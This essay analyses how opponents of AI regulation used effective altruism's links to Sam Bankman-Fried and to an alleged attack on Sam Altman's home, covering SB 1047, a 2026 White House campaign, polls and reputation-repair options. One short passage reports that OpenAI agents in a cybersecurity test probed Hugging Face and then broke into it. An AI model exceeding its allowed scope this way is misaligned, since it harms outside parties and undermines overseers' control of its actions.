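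The evidence about Moreno-Gama is ambiguous. In December 2025 he wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Weiss-Blatt points to *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 2024 documentary featuring Elmore, but midnight has been a common image for catastrophe since atomic scientists invented the Doomsday Clock, so the resemblance proves little. If he was psychotic, his illness may explain the attack better than anything he read. That would not refute Weiss-Blatt, though, because she worries most about vulnerable people, who may take their fears from whatever people around them are discussing.

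Her argument also applies to people she does not name, because if describing the danger counts as incitement, AI companies have been guilty of it too. As some people pointed out in reply to Krishnan, Altman and other industry leaders have warned that AI could cause mass unemployment or mass destruction. Hours after the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", although he also asked for calmer rhetoric.

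If the danger is real, people who stay silent about it for fear of how one unstable listener might react also do harm, because they leave everyone else without the information they need to demand safety rules. If it isn't real, the warnings have no benefit to offset any violence they inspire. How much risk of violence is worth accepting therefore depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is, which the two sides already disagreed about.

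They could still agree on wording. A speaker can say that AI might kill everyone without giving a date, treating the outcome as certain or making one executive the villain. The title of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is frightening but conditional, which leaves readers the option of supporting a law against building it. Agustín Covarrubias, whose organisation Kairos encourages people to work on AI risk, rejects blaming the AI safety community for the attack. But he accepts that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and he wants the community to work actively against radicalisation.

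PauseAI argues that peaceful movements prevent violence, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, similarly says that organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, offers some support for this view. He notes that the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns, and he thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups like PauseAI.

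The two cases closest to these groups give the theory mixed support. Moreno-Gama found both organisations, and both enforced their rules against him, but a warning and a threatened ban did not stop the attack that prosecutors describe. Kirchner had colleagues, a cause and a leading role, and still reportedly wanted to abandon nonviolence. However, his colleagues noticed and told the authorities, whereas a man planning alone would have had no colleagues to do so. Court records don't include people whom such groups have talked out of violence, so these two cases probably understate how useful the groups are.

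## How opponents used the association, and what happened to policy

Within two days of the attack on Sam Altman's home, a White House adviser had blamed "doomers" in general for one man's alleged crime. Opponents of AI regulation have used Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud in much the same way. Only 1% to 2% of Americans could explain effective altruism in 2025, so anyone who wants to use Bankman-Fried's link to the movement first has to tell people about the movement.

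Opponents usually start by naming a group, which makes scattered researchers, donors and companies look like a single organisation. They then mention the group's beliefs that will sound strangest to their audience, such as concern for the welfare of shrimp, and link the group to a person whom people can recognise and dislike. Once listeners know the label, opponents can answer a proposal for compulsory safety tests by saying who supports it, without discussing whether the tests would work. Opponents of the civil rights movement used the word "communist" in a similar way.

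The label also saves time. A senator's aide might need an afternoon to judge whether a model could deceive its testers, but only a few seconds to learn that friends of a convicted fraudster are worried about it. Some of this information is useful, since legislators should know who pays their advisers, but she still doesn't know whether the tests are a good idea.

### Bankman-Fried's political money

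Before FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried was one of the largest political donors in the United States. In the 2022 election cycle he publicly gave about $40 million, mostly to Democrats and groups that supported them. The race most closely connected to EA was a Democratic primary for a U.S. House seat in Oregon. Protect Our Future, a political action committee he funded, spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who had worked on AI policy and pandemic prevention. Rival candidates attacked the outside money, and Flynn lost heavily in May 2022. His tie to a cryptocurrency billionaire was therefore a liability six months before the fraud became public.

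Prosecutors later alleged that Bankman-Fried had spent more than $100 million of customers' money on political donations, some of it in colleagues' names, which hid the source. One colleague, Ryan Salame, gave more than $20 million to Republicans and pleaded guilty to a campaign finance crime. FTX's new managers asked politicians to return the money, and many did so or gave it to charity. Bankman-Fried had also lobbied for a bill on cryptocurrency trading, which Congress never passed.

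These effects on officials are well documented, but they concern money and cryptocurrency. There is no comparable record of a member of Congress changing position on AI because of Bankman-Fried's donations. Most claims about AI came later. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, argues that the heads of AI companies now ask for regulation much as Bankman-Fried did for cryptocurrency, and that this is "no accident". An AI company could want rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But Strom's main evidence is that the people involved know each other and share donors, which would be equally true if they sincerely feared AI.

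### Congressional fellows and the OpenAI board

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics worried that the fellows would steer Congress towards remote dangers and licences that favoured the biggest companies. Open Philanthropy did provide the funding, but the fellows' influence was much harder to establish. Congress passed no broad AI law in 2023 or 2024. In December 2023 Politico also reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, had helped to fund a different set of AI fellows in senators' offices, so effective altruists were not the only outside funders.

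In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST, the federal standards agency, about its plans to fund outside research for the new US AI Safety Institute. They complained that findings in AI safety research were often "self-referential" and had not benefited from enough expert criticism. Politico reported that one planned partner was the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The letter is good evidence that some legislators distrusted the field, but its complaints were about the quality of the research and the openness of the process, and would have made sense without the Bankman-Fried scandal.

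The following March, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were in revolt over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with ties to EA. The Commerce Department appointed him a month later anyway.

The OpenAI crisis came between the Politico report and the committee's letter. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'".

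OpenAI later hired a law firm to review Altman's dismissal. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the board had lost trust in him and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. The claim that effective altruists fired him to slow AI down is therefore poorly supported. It was still useful to opponents because Altman was famous and two of the directors had publicly known ties to the movement. No official is known to have changed a policy because of it. The effect was probably larger inside companies, where founders now had a reason to keep people with ties to effective altruism off their boards.

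### The fight over SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, its developer would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down. The state could have sued developers over catastrophic harm. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors, which let many critics present the bill as the work of effective altruists or doomers.

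The legislature still passed the bill by large majorities. Eight California Democrats in Congress and much of the technology industry urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He didn't mention effective altruism. His stated reasons may not have been his real ones, but heavy lobbying by an important local industry is enough to explain the veto.

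A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Wiener also wrote. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Some of the same groups sponsored both bills, so if their reputation had been the main obstacle in 2024, it should have been an obstacle in 2025 too. The second bill's weaker obligations seem to have mattered more than the groups' reputation.

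### The campaign of September 2026

David Sacks, the investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, had already used the campaign's main theme the previous autumn. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. Its supposed backers included Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the funding for hundreds of groups to a small circle of donors.

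Weiss-Blatt is right that the funding is concentrated, but that doesn't show that the donors created the public's distrust. People can worry about AI without any influence from a donor-funded think tank. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. When he talked about machines killing people, he mentioned the film *Terminator*.

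In early September 2026, people inside the AI companies drew much more attention to AI risk. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay asking the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Altman endorsed the essay. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the presenters of All-In, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, portrayed the alarm as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

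Three days after that episode, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a live interview at the podcast's conference. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said of the idea that AI would take over. On social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments, Scribner reports. Around the same time, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and his under secretary, Emil Michael, called its ideology "dangerous", according to Forlini. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described this as an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

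Hegseth's department had a grievance against Anthropic unrelated to Bankman-Fried. The company had resisted some military uses of its AI, citing mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded by calling the company a "supply chain risk", according to the newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast critical of the whole industry. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as in effect a licensing regime. The attacks on EA therefore also gave the administration a new way to attack a company it was already fighting.

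Commentators also pointed to the movement's strange beliefs and its association with Bankman-Fried. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, cited shrimp welfare and compared effective altruists to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. He is a senior executive at Palantir, which sells software to the military. Carroll (2026), in *Effective altruism*, called the movement the "atheist religion" of the global tech elite. Strom focused on Bankman-Fried because of his investment in Anthropic. The FTX estate has since sold the shares, so the investment no longer gives him any influence.

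### The memo about Dario Amodei

The following week, a memo combining all these elements began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that a political adviser to Trump wrote it with the president in mind. They don't name the adviser, who does not work for the White House.

According to the memo, effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families". The author names Amodei among the people who built the EA network and emphasizes his family. His sister Daniela is Anthropic's president, and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy. The author also brings up abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without directly tying any of them to Amodei.

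The memo also mentions Bankman-Fried but doesn't link him to these issues either. Mentioning him is still useful, because naming a fraudster and a chief executive in the same document makes readers think of them together, which is one of the conditions for scandal spillover.

The memo is partly accurate. Anthropic has had close ties to EA through its early staff, its funders and the Amodei family, but Dario Amodei was not a founder of the movement and has said he is not a member. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, said EA is "not a theme of the organization". These denials can be true despite the ties, because people can share donors, relatives and ideas with a movement without joining it. But Anthropic also had a good reason to play down the ties, because its stock market flotation was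 approaching.

The memo may not have changed many minds in the White House. Months earlier, Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, and officials advised against it because, as one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird". But the memo gave officials who already disliked him a shared explanation for their dislike, which they could also apply to anyone else with ties to EA.

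### Critics outside the administration

Effective altruism also had critics outside Trump's camp. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and that its statements on AI safety were "bullshit". Strict regulation could cost such an investor money, but other critics have no obvious financial interest. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 quotes the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru as calling the movement "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics". Gyauch-Lewis argues in The New Republic that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified their hoarding of wealth.

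Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes a more practical objection. She imagines a country that barely regulates drones and, instead of paying aviation experts to study collisions, pays bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The joke uses the label to make AI safety researchers look ridiculous without examining their findings. But Greenwood objects that these researchers have displaced ordinary regulation, whereas Trump and Sacks want less regulation.

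Greenwood and Sacks criticize the same people, but their arguments support different policies. A legislator who accepted Greenwood's argument would hire more engineers and write more rules, while one who accepted Sacks's would write fewer rules. Both attacks lower trust in the people they target, and criticism from both left and right may convince listeners who would dismiss either side alone.

### Polls before and after the attacks

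Forlini suggests that the campaign may have backfired, but relies on a Politico poll that was taken too early to show this. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the pollster surveyed 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September, just as the officials' attacks were beginning. The result is therefore closer to a baseline than to a measure of the campaign's effect.

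The table collects figures by party where the pollsters published them.

| Poll and date | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| Pew, June 2026 | The same | 52% | 56% | 49% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% | – | – |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | The same | 53% | – | – |
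| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are "very serious" | – | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | about 75% | about 50% |

The 2025 party figures come from Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). The 2026 Pew figures and Quinnipiac's March result come from Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). The September figures on very serious risks come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

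Quinnipiac is the only pollster in the table that asked the same question before and after the campaign began. The share of people who expected more harm than good fell by two points, which could easily be chance. This counts against both a large backlash and a large success. But the question was about daily life, so it could miss a change in how people think about extinction.

More people did say in September that they feared extinction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters had told The Argument a few months earlier that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The 46-point difference doesn't measure an increase, because someone can be somewhat concerned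 about an event she considers unlikely. People also differed on which danger worried them more. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

A better sign of growing fear is a question YouGov asked both in 2023 and recently. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Fear of extinction has clearly grown since 2023, but nearly all of the growth may have been among liberals.

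Support for policy was higher and much less partisan. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, asked a similar question and found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritised safety. The 24-point gap in the YouGov poll on very serious risks is more than three times as wide as this 7-point gap. Republicans who don't see AI as a grave danger may still think that a powerful product needs testing.

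Trust in the people who warn about AI risk is harder to interpret. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction really believed it, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People may generally distrust AI executives but still believe them when they say their own products are dangerous. None of these polls asked about trust in independent AI safety researchers, who had no product to sell and were also targets of the campaign.

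### Events that happened at the same time

Any effect of the campaign is hard to separate from the effect of the news that provoked it. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day the Politico poll came out, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's agents had probed the platform for weaknesses two months before the break-in. These stories gave people a concrete reason to worry that did not depend on anyone's philosophy.

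The companies' own leaders were another influence on opinion. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all called for slower development. A manufacturer's warning that its product may kill people is informative even to someone who has never heard of effective altruism. The administration was partly responding to these warnings, so a simple comparison of opinion before and after early September would combine the effect of the warnings with that of the administration's attacks.

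Later events complicate comparisons with October and November. *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?* (Torres, 2026) describes an October attack on French supermarkets in which hackers, perhaps using AI agents, set refrigerators to defrost and ruined millions of dollars' worth of food. Election advertising, some of it about AI, also peaked in October.

### Why rising concern doesn't prove that the attacks failed

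Suppose that 49% of Republicans are worried about AI in August. The break-in and the chief executives' warnings would by themselves raise this to 60%, but the attacks persuade some Republicans that the warnings are a left-wing scheme, and a poll finds 54%. The attacks would have prevented six points of an eleven-point increase, but newspapers would report that worry had risen by five points despite them.

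The low Republican figures in late September are consistent with something like this. But the gap between the parties in Pew's surveys had already grown before the campaign, from one point in June 2025 to seven in June 2026. An earlier YouGov survey found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. The September polls show wider gaps on some questions, but nobody had asked those questions in the same words in August. Republicans may instead have been following a president who had favoured fast AI development since he took office.

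A message test from before the campaign suggests that conservatives already had little trust in AI leaders' warnings. The research firm Engagious (2026) tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Respondents supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. If that is typical, discrediting Amodei would do little to reduce conservatives' support for regulation, because that support did not depend on him.

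Party loyalty may also have limited the attacks' effect. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Only about half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it, and roughly three in ten trusted neither party. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans had no opinion on his AI policy. People who don't know their party's position can't easily follow it, though the campaign may have been an attempt to tell them what it was.

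Showing the memo's claims to a random half of a large group of Republicans could help distinguish between these explanations, but no one appears to have published such an experiment. The existing polls rule out a collapse in public concern, but not moderate effects in either direction among Republicans.

The campaign could also have influenced officials without affecting voters. A Republican senator who favours testing powerful models might leave the bill to a Democrat because she fears the president's allies would call her a friend of effective altruists. No poll in the table would detect this kind of courtesy stigma.

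Basu reports that people in AI labs feared this outcome, in which warning about catastrophic risk becomes a sign of opposition to Trump. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes Humans First, an advocacy group that seeks support from Trump's base. Effective altruists' role in the group's origins led some Trump allies to wonder whether it was "astroturf", a front for wealthy interests. Yet more than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The association with effective altruism did not stop people who already wanted this policy from supporting it.

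### Bills, executive orders and the midterms

Congress had resisted the administration on AI well before September 2026. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted against a moratorium on state AI laws (Tech Brew, 2025). Republican leaders tried again to block state laws through the annual defence bill, but by early December Congress had refused a second time (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025), and the White House was turning to executive action. Sacks had publicised his "Doomer Industrial Complex" only weeks earlier, but this evidently didn't win over Congress, where Senator Josh Hawley and other Republicans had their own worries about children, jobs and safety.

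The administration then adopted part of what AI safety advocates wanted, even though some of its officials apparently despised the movement. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in the spring of 2026, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The Commerce Department centre that reviews them is the renamed US AI Safety Institute. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* compares the arrangement to the one under President Biden.

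Trump later weakened a plan for 90-day reviews. Basu reports that Sacks and industry leaders had told him that three months was an eternity in AI and that delay would help China. This is the best-documented case of opponents changing AI policy in 2026, and it happened three months before the campaign against EA. They succeeded with an argument about speed and with direct access to the president. Bankman-Fried doesn't seem to have played a role.

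No public record so far shows a Republican abandoning an AI bill because of the September attacks. This is weak evidence that none did, since a legislator who quietly decided against sponsoring a bill would leave no record. Most voters still wanted new regulations in an early October Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). The White House had been at odds with part of its base for months. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), Dean Ball, who led the writing of the administration's AI Action Plan, said in May that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

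Opponents of regulation also spent heavily on the November midterms. Sacks endorsed an operation worth more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favoured tougher rules. Earlier, a different group, the AI industry-funded political action committee Leading the Future, had chosen as its first target Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that the attack helped his campaign. Being attacked by an industry that voters distrust can be an advantage, though this was one reporter's judgement early in a crowded race.

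Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and will take control in January 2027. Transformer's analysis found that AI industry campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits The Argument's early summer poll, in which only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Voters had many other reasons to reject Trump's party, so the result doesn't show what they thought of his campaign against effective altruism.

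The election improved the prospects for legislation. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, although Trump could still veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, including many Republicans. The attacks on effective altruism may therefore matter most in 2027, if they have made those Republicans reluctant to be seen siding with Amodei.

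## Which responses limit the damage

AI safety organisations can't avoid their own pasts the way a Republican who fears being seen with Amodei can avoid him. After a scandal, they can condemn the offender, play down the connection or change their name, say nothing, commission an investigation and reform themselves, or let people with no link to the scandal make the argument using independent evidence.

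The best response depends partly on the accusation. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed participants a job interview with an accountant who was accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the alleged fault was ignorance of the tax rules, but a denial restored more when it was deliberate dishonesty. This seems to be because people think anyone can learn the rules, but take an admission of dishonesty as evidence of bad character. However, trust suffered when evidence of guilt appeared after a denial.

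An organisation that took FTX's money could be accused both of knowing about the fraud and of misjudging a donor. It should deny the first if it didn't know, and admit the second if it did misjudge the donor. The experiments are only a rough guide, because they involved a job applicant, who is very different from a social movement.

### Condemning the offender

By disavowing an offender, an organisation tells people that it does not share the offender's standards. In the Austrian climate experiment, moderates gained from the presence of radicals only if the moderates distanced themselves from them. But Roehm and Tybout found that a denial can backfire if the audience had not yet linked the denier to the scandal, so an organisation should probably address its donors and partners before the public.

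In December 2023, soon after Bankman-Fried's conviction, Effective Ventures strongly condemned fraud and his actions. This was weak evidence of good faith, because a charity that had known about the fraud could have said the same. The settlement announced in the same statement was better evidence because it cost $26.8 million, though it was not purely voluntary, since the FTX estate could have sued. Effective Ventures also promised that new donations would not pay for the settlement. The money had come either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use, so people had less reason to stop giving.

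Disavowals fail to limit the damage when they require no sacrifice from the group and contain nothing that anyone can check. PauseAI's statement about the attack on Altman's home was more useful because it included details of what the suspect had done on the group's server and how its moderators had responded.

### A new name for Open Philanthropy

A new name may stop people from connecting an organisation with a scandal, at least until somebody reminds them. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organisation had mostly served Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation but now worked with many other donors. For example, a fund to reduce lead poisoning had raised more than $125 million from a dozen partners. Outsiders also confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations, and "open"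 had partly referred to its early habit of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which it gave up as it grew.

The explanation mentions neither EA nor FTX. They may have played no part in the name change, because hardly any Americans had heard of Open Philanthropy, so it had little reputation with the public. But a billionaire deciding where to give is much more likely to know about its history with EA, and a new name might make it easier to approach such donors. Moskovitz's complaints about the burden of defending unusual projects make this motive plausible, although there is no direct evidence for it.

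The new name does little to hide Coefficient Giving's ties to EA. The organisation said that one of its funds would continue to support EA work. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles funders and campaign groups, added the change to its history of the organisation. Jacobin used the new name when it attacked EA's spending a year later. The Centre for Effective Altruism decided in its March 2025 strategy not to rename itself, which seems sensible for an organisation whose job is to look after the EA community.

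### Anthropic's distance from effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance themselves without changing a name. When Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in 2025, she said she was "not the expert" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, an EA Forum post from that March, sets these remarks beside the company's known ties:

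- Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Amanda Askell was the 67th.
- He once shared a house with Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions.
- Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, three of EA's largest funders, were early investors in Anthropic.

A commenter added that the couple's 2017 wedding website had described them both as excited about effective altruism. Others thought it unfair to quote a wedding website, but the description made the claim of being "not the expert" hard to believe.

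None of this proves that the Amodeis are effective altruists now. People change their minds, and many people in EA seriously disagree with Anthropic's decision to build powerful AI. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist found the quotations misleading but pointed out that journalists often look for the most damaging thing a person has said. According to a comment on *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma*, Askell displays her pledge prominently on her website, which suggests she isn't trying to hide it.

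Still, an answer such as "many people here came from EA, but I don't consider myself part of it" would have been just as easy to give and much harder to attack. The distancing also failed in its apparent aim. The memo that Curi and Caputo obtained in September 2026 called the family's links to EA "The Anthropic knot", even though the Amodeis had spent more than a year denying that they belonged to the movement.

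Distancing can also hurt the people who don't do it. Suppose a journalist can name ten effective altruists, one of whom is a fraudster. If six of the other nine stop using the label, the fraudster is one of only four she can name. Each person who leaves may be making a reasonable choice, but together they damage the label's reputation for everyone who keeps it.

Many people have honest reasons to call themselves "EA-adjacent", and someone who gives such a reason openly isn't hiding a tie to the movement. Some commenters on *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* felt that the movement's leaders had betrayed them. Others agreed with its principles but not its culture, or wanted people to judge their arguments without assuming they belonged to a group.

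### Legal silence after FTX

Silence gives opposing lawyers nothing to quote and avoids telling new people about a scandal, but it does little to restore trust among those who already know. In *Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007), Ferrin, Kim and colleagues compared apologies and denials with a refusal to comment. Refusing to comment was a poor response to accusations about both integrity and competence. It neither asserted innocence, as a denial would, nor promised improvement, as an apology would.

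Effective Ventures had better reasons than most to stay silent. Robinson writes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that after FTX collapsed, the charity's lawyers repeatedly advised that any public statement carried significant legal risk. He became head of the American branch in January 2023, after the first decisions. In November and December 2022, staff and board members needed central approval for all public comments about FTX. By February 2023, they needed it only for comments on the charity's legal structure or its relationship with FTX.

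The charity also didn't yet know the facts. It needed time to work out even how much FTX money it held, because several entities had sent money to two branches, which had spent some of it and were still waiting for more. And a careless remark by one project could have led to legal costs for about a dozen others, some of which didn't want to discuss FTX at all.

These reasons weakened once the charity settled with the estate in December 2023. *We need an independent investigation*, an EA Forum post written 20 months after the bankruptcy, complains that no EA leader had yet set out the basic facts of Bankman-Fried's relationship with the movement. He had been one of the largest donors to 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism before he founded Alameda. He had also worked for the Centre for about two months and sat on its board. The post reports finding only one acknowledgement of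 the board seat, in a footnote in William MacAskill's reflections of April 2024.

The post also cites a New Yorker report that somebody warned a private online group of EA leaders in July 2022 that the government was investigating Bankman-Fried. MacAskill told the magazine that he didn't recall seeing the warning. According to the post, no leader had publicly acknowledged it except to deny having seen it. The explanation may be innocent, such as busy people skimming the message, but readers who get no explanation will probably imagine something worse.

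### What the Effective Ventures investigation could settle

An investigation can separate innocent people from guilty ones, and reforms can make a repeat less likely. Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011) found that penalties and new controls restored trust to the extent that people saw them as signs of repentance. So it matters who conducts the investigation, what question they answer and whether outsiders can see the result.

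The law firm Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including trustees and project leaders, had known of the fraud at FTX. Its investigation began soon after FTX collapsed and ended in September 2023. The team reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents and interviewed dozens of people. Legal fees for this and related work came to more than $750,000, according to Robinson.

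The charity published the conclusion but not the report. It said publishing the report could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal protections. Halperin (2023), who led the investigation, publicly confirmed that the charity's summary was accurate. He had a reputation to lose, having spent 11 years as a prosecutor in the office that later prosecuted Bankman-Fried, but the charity was his client.

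The Charity Commission, Britain's charity regulator, provided a more independent check. Its own inquiry found no wrongdoing, according to Effective Ventures (2024). The Commission said it was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets and deal with conflicts of interest. Two of those trustees, MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, had also held positions at FTX's foundation and took no part in discussions about FTX.

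Neither inquiry settled the critics' main question, which was whether EA leaders had shown poor judgement. *We need an independent investigation* makes that complaint, while calling it "incredibly unlikely" that any EA leader knew of the fraud. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the charity's board, said that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person and then shown no interest in reform. She wanted an external investigation with public results. Effective Ventures had a strong denial of dishonesty but had not fully answered the charge of incompetence, for which the accountant experiment suggests an apology works better.

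Some of the charity's reforms were substantial. It appointed chief executives, hired more lawyers and experienced finance staff, and made whistleblowing easier. Robinson also admits that in 2022 some projects spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet sent. But he told the Washington Post that replacing the board was part of the reform, although Kagan had left because she thought reform was lacking. His later explanation was more accurate because it listed disagreement with EA's leadership among the reasons for the turnover.

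Robinson doubts that a further investigation would help. Many people with useful information would talk only in confidence, so the investigator could not publish enough to convince sceptics. Outsiders might misunderstand the community, and nobody would trust insiders to judge themselves. Despite these difficulties, the charity could have published the investigators' questions in advance, including some about judgement, and then answered each briefly without naming witnesses. That would probably have answered more doubts than a single sentence about the fraud.

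### Other messengers

If listeners distrust effective altruists, other people can warn them about AI risk. *The Philadelphia Inquirer*'s "Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity" (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or technology learned to explain the danger of rogue AI. Viewers already trust these creators and have no reason to associate them with FTX.

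Using a new messenger works only if the messenger is more than a front for the movement. The Washington Examiner quotes an accusation that the movement had hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover". If viewers learn from an opponent that an AI safety group trained or paid their favourite creator, they may stop trusting both. Creators can reduce this risk by disclosing the support themselves and disagreeing with the group when they want to.

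There is little good evidence about which messengers persuade people of AI risk. A proper test would give everyone the same warning and randomly vary the speaker. Researchers have done this for some claims about AI, for example by attributing information about its environmental impact to a scientist or a journalist. No published experiment appears to have compared a warning of catastrophe from a known effective altruist with the same warning from someone else.

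The closest studies vary the message as well as the source. *AI x-risk in the news* measured how worried people were before and after they saw real news items. Average concern rose by 1.5 points after items from The Economist and CNN, compared with 0.9 after a Fox News article and 0.7 after a Fox News video. The report suggests that reputable outlets are more persuasive, but the difference could equally come from what each item said or who saw it.

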